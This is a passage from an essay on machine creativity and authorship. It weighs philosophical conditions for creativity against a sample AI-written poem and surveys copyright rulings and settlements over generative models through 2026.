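Gaut requires understanding for creativity because he wants to exclude purely mechanical search. A burglar who opens a safe by trying every combination, for example, needs no insight into locks. FunSearch raises a similar doubt, because the program that judged its results could only check cap sets.

The best-known argument that computers can't understand anything is John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980. Searle imagined himself in a room, using a rulebook to answer Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside would think that someone inside understood Chinese, but Searle would understand none of it. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Many philosophers have replied that the whole system, including the rulebook and records, might understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't.

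If creativity requires understanding, whether a model can be creative depends largely on what understanding involves. If a maker understands a metaphor when they can explain why it works, adapt it for a different reader and recognise a worse version, then understanding comes in degrees and researchers can test for it. Current models can do a good deal of this. If understanding requires conscious experience, no test of the output will settle whether a model has it, and a model could pass every practical test and still not count as creative.

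Evaluation is easier to measure, and models still judge open-ended work unreliably. That is a good reason to give a model less credit for a poem than for a proof, since a proof checker can supply the judgement the model lacks. But some poets also judge their own work poorly, so weak evaluation counts against a maker's claim to originality without ruling it out.

### The giant gourd

Zappulli draws his argument for a living body from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text that took shape late in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). In one of its stories, Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than a hundred pounds. He uses it as a water container, but it is too heavy to lift. He then splits it to make a ladle, which is too big to dip into anything, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

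On Zappulli's reading, Huizi fails because he considers only the uses for gourds that his culture has taught him. Boden would look for the missing creativity in what Huizi does with his ideas. Zappulli finds an account in the *Zhuangzi* in which creativity begins earlier, with how a person sees the gourd. The text describes reality as having a natural pattern independent of human purposes, but also as a "big clump" that people can carve up in various ways. The world therefore limits how we can represent it but allows more than one way. Zappulli compares this to an inkblot, in which different people see different things.

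Zappulli concludes that to be creative is to find a fresh way of perceiving things, and that this takes a living body, which can act on its surroundings and try out several ways of making sense of them. He describes language models as composing text from tokens they already have. That is true but doesn't show much, since his own essay is also made of words he already had. His stronger point is that Huizi could have recombined "gourd", "water" and "carry" indefinitely without ever seeing the gourd as a boat.

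But Zhuangzi doesn't touch the gourd either. Huizi destroyed it before telling him about it, so Zhuangzi works from a verbal description, as a language model does when a psychologist asks it for unusual uses of a shoe. Zappulli could answer that the description helped Zhuangzi only because he had lifted gourds and sat in boats. That may well be how people find new uses for things. But to show that machines can't, Zappulli would have to show that there is no other way to learn that a large hollow thing floats and can hold a person, and models have evidently learned this from text and pictures.

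A robot that handled real gourds might meet the condition if interacting with the world is enough, but not if the body must be alive, however much the robot discovered. One possible reason for requiring life is that living things have needs. Huizi wanted something to hold water, and a gourd is useful or useless only to someone who wants something. A model can list fifty uses for a gourd without wanting any of them. This difference is real, but it seems to explain why someone would look for a new use more than how they find one.

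### Judging only the work

Someone who holds that only the product counts can set all these conditions aside. On this view, a new and good poem is creative regardless of its origin. The literary critics William Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley defended a similar view for other reasons, arguing in *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946) that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem. They were writing about how to judge literature, not how to define creativity, but their view would make a machine's lack of intentions irrelevant to how good its poem is.

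Readers can't tell whether a work is novel from its text alone. Sarkar discusses a comic story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a modern author, Pierre Menard, composes passages identical to parts of *Don Quixote* without copying them. The narrator finds Menard's version far richer than Cervantes's because the same words mean something different coming from a twentieth-century writer. The two texts also differ in originality, but to see this a reader has to know what existed before and what the author had read. Even the standard definition therefore requires some facts about where a work came from.

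Sarkar answers the charge of mechanised plagiarism by questioning the view behind it, that creativity consists of new information plus an author's intention and that reuse without attribution is plagiarism. Sarkar calls this view valid but gives examples of communities that judge differently. Conceptual artists treat the procedure as the creative work and its execution as routine. Nobody expects the Dadaist Hannah Höch to have credited the photographers whose pictures she cut out of magazines. Jazz musicians quote other people's melodies in their solos, and audiences admire them for it. Since almost all influence on any work goes unacknowledged, Sarkar concludes that reuse without attribution can't be a universal reason to deny that AI is creative.

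Quotation in jazz shows that unattributed reuse is not always plagiarism, but the source still gets credit because informed listeners recognise the tune. The jazz example does not defend a language model's reproduction of a sentence by a living poet, because the user and anyone who reads the result may have no idea that it is a quotation.

Sarkar's view that communities decide what is creative can also count against models. In October 2022, people who made AI art in the style of well-known manga artists faced fierce opposition, including death threats, from Japan's manga community. Sarkar points out that the manga industry had long tolerated fan art that reused its characters, and had even encouraged some of it. If a community's judgement is final, AI art was not acceptable creative work in that community, though it might have been in another. Otherwise, someone still has to say which conditions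 a community should apply.

### One poem under different conditions

Suppose a woman asks a language model for a short poem about her late father's toolbox. The model writes one in which his spirit level is "still looking for the horizon". She sends it unchanged to a magazine, which prints it. Readers admire it, and nobody finds an earlier poem with that image. Whether the model was creative depends on which condition for creativity one applies.

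| Condition | Was the model creative? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The work is new and valuable (standard definition) | Yes | An earlier poem with the same image |
| The idea was new to its maker (Boden) | Probably | Finding the image in the training text |
| The idea doesn't derive from other people (strict reading of Lovelace) | No | Nothing, and few poets would pass |
| The maker had a purpose and was responsible (Gaut, Paul and Stokes) | Probably not | Evidence that the model has aims of its own |
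| The maker understood and evaluated the work (Gaut) | Partly | How well it explains the image and rejects worse ones |
| The maker has a living body (Zappulli) | No | Nothing about the poem |
| The community accepts it as creative (Sarkar) | Yes, so far | Readers learning that a model wrote it |

People can agree about every fact in this example and still disagree about the model. Closer study of the poem could affect the first two verdicts, but not the verdict on a living body. When someone says that models "just aren't original", it helps to ask whether any possible poem would change their mind. If not, they are objecting to the maker rather than to the poems.

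The woman also meets some of the conditions but not others. She had the purpose, and she recognised that the poem was good enough to send, but she didn't think of the spirit level. If she tried to register the poem for copyright, American officials would have to decide whether she had done enough to be its author.

### What copyright law has decided

US copyright law sets a very low standard for originality. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a work must be created independently and show at least minimal creativity. An alphabetical list of telephone subscribers wasn't creative enough. The court added that if two poets who knew nothing of each other wrote identical poems, both poems would be original. This standard is close to Boden's newness to the maker, because a work doesn't have to be new in history to meet it.

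Fenwick and Jurcys (2023), in *Originality and the Future of Copyright in an Age of Generative AI*, argue that this standard is durable enough to deal with generative models. Their main example is the DJ David Guetta, who had one program write a verse in the style of the rapper Eminem and another speak it in Eminem's voice, then set the result to music. They divide such work into conception, prompting, generation, refining and deployment, and look for human creativity across the whole process. They deny that any work is purely AI-generated, because someone always has to prompt, refine or approve it.

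The computer scientist Stephen Thaler, by contrast, claimed that his "Creativity Machine" made the picture *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* on its own, but the Copyright Office refused to register it (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court agreed with the Office that a human being must be the author "in the first instance", noting that the Copyright Act assumes authors who can own property, have heirs and die. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but it could still take up the question later.

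The court didn't decide how much a person must contribute. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that Thaler had named the machine as the author and so gave up any argument that he was the author. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology of the time, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors. One of its examples was a prompt for a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The program supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand to hold the paper. Copyright can still protect a user's own text or drawings if they remain visible in the output, as well as the user's changes to the output or creative arrangement of several outputs. The woman with the toolbox poem would probably have no copyright in it unless she rewrote it.

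No court has yet ruled on whether image models are collage tools. In August 2024, in the suit by Andersen and the other artists, Judge William Orrick found it plausible that a model could itself be an infringing copy of their work. According to NYU JIPEL, a law journal, he noted that this depended on whether the model contained the works in some form, and left the question for summary judgment. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he moved the summary judgment hearing to 29 September 2027.

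In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether models contain copies. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that the weights of Stable Diffusion had never contained or stored infringing copies of Getty's photographs, according to Adde (2026). A week later, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court found that the lyrics of nine songs were "reproducibly contained" in two of OpenAI's models and held that such memorisation is reproduction.

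These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich case concerned lyrics that the models could reproduce, whereas Getty hadn't claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. According to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty's appeal instead concerns whether something must store an actual copy to be an "infringing copy". One model can memorise some works and learn only general patterns from others, so whether it contains copies may depend on the work.

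Neither case was over by late 2026. Getty's appeal was due to be heard in November, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and OpenAI has appealed to a higher court in Munich. In July 2026 the regional court in Munich also ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognisable copy.

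These rulings cannot settle whether machines are creative, because the judges were deciding who owns a work or who has to pay. The reasons in *Thaler* would apply even to a machine that wrote better than Shakespeare, since it would still have no children to inherit its royalties. The law also differs between countries. In 1988, the British Parliament made the author of a computer-generated work the person who arranged for its creation, even if no human had written any of it. Evidence of copying doesn't settle whether a model is original either. A model that has memorised nine songs could still write a new one, and a model could produce nothing but clichés without having memorised anything.

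### Who deserves the credit?

Crediting a model as an author causes practical problems. In January 2023 the *Science* journals and several other publishers barred researchers from listing ChatGPT as an author, partly because, as Sarkar reports, authors have to answer for what a paper says and ChatGPT can't. Paul and Stokes's condition also counts against crediting a model, but for a different reason, which is that a maker that can't be responsible doesn't merit praise.

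But a model can satisfy a less demanding notion of authorship. Sarkar borrows it from Michel Foucault, who took it from Saint Jerome's criteria for deciding which texts belong to one author. The texts should be of similar quality, agree in doctrine, share a style and not mention anything that happened after the author's death. Language models have recognisable styles, and without a web search they have no information about events after their training data ends. Naming the model as an author in this sense lets readers know what kind of text to expect, without treating the model as someone who deserves thanks.

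Users deserve more credit the more they decide. Sarkar thinks AI moves knowledge work from producing material towards "critical integration", which means judging a model's output and fitting it into a larger piece of work. By that standard, someone who types one line and accepts the first answer has done very little. Alpöge did a great deal for the Riemann proof, because he chose the analogy and the setting to pursue it in. Giving either person full credit for steps that only the model found would be misleading.

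The people who wrote the training data contributed the most in total and are the hardest to credit individually. In earlier work, Sarkar argued against the phrase "human-AI collaboration" on the grounds that the real collaborators are the people who supplied the data. If a model learned from 11 trillion words, roughly as many as Llama 3 did, a 90,000-word novel would make up about one part in 120 million. A company that shared a billion dollars equally among those words would pay the novelist about eight dollars. Equal shares are a poor measure of influence, though. When a model reproduces a particular song, the songwriter's contribution is obvious, but there may be no particular person to credit for the line about the spirit level.

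The payments authors have received depend on how companies obtained their works, not on the works' influence. In July 2026 a judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors who said the company had pirated their books, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that the training was fair use but that Anthropic's wider library of books was not, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Denied Bid to Delay Groundbreaking AI Copyright Trial* reports. Other American judges may not follow him on training. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a company that had copied material owned by Thomson Reuters to build its training data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). That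 case concerned a legal research tool, not a generative model.

The Anthropic settlement came to about $3,000 for each eligible book, before lawyers' fees. A novelist whose book was in the pirated library could claim a share even if her writing never affected the model's output. If Anthropic had instead bought and scanned a copy of her book, the settlement would have paid her nothing, however much the model had learned from it.
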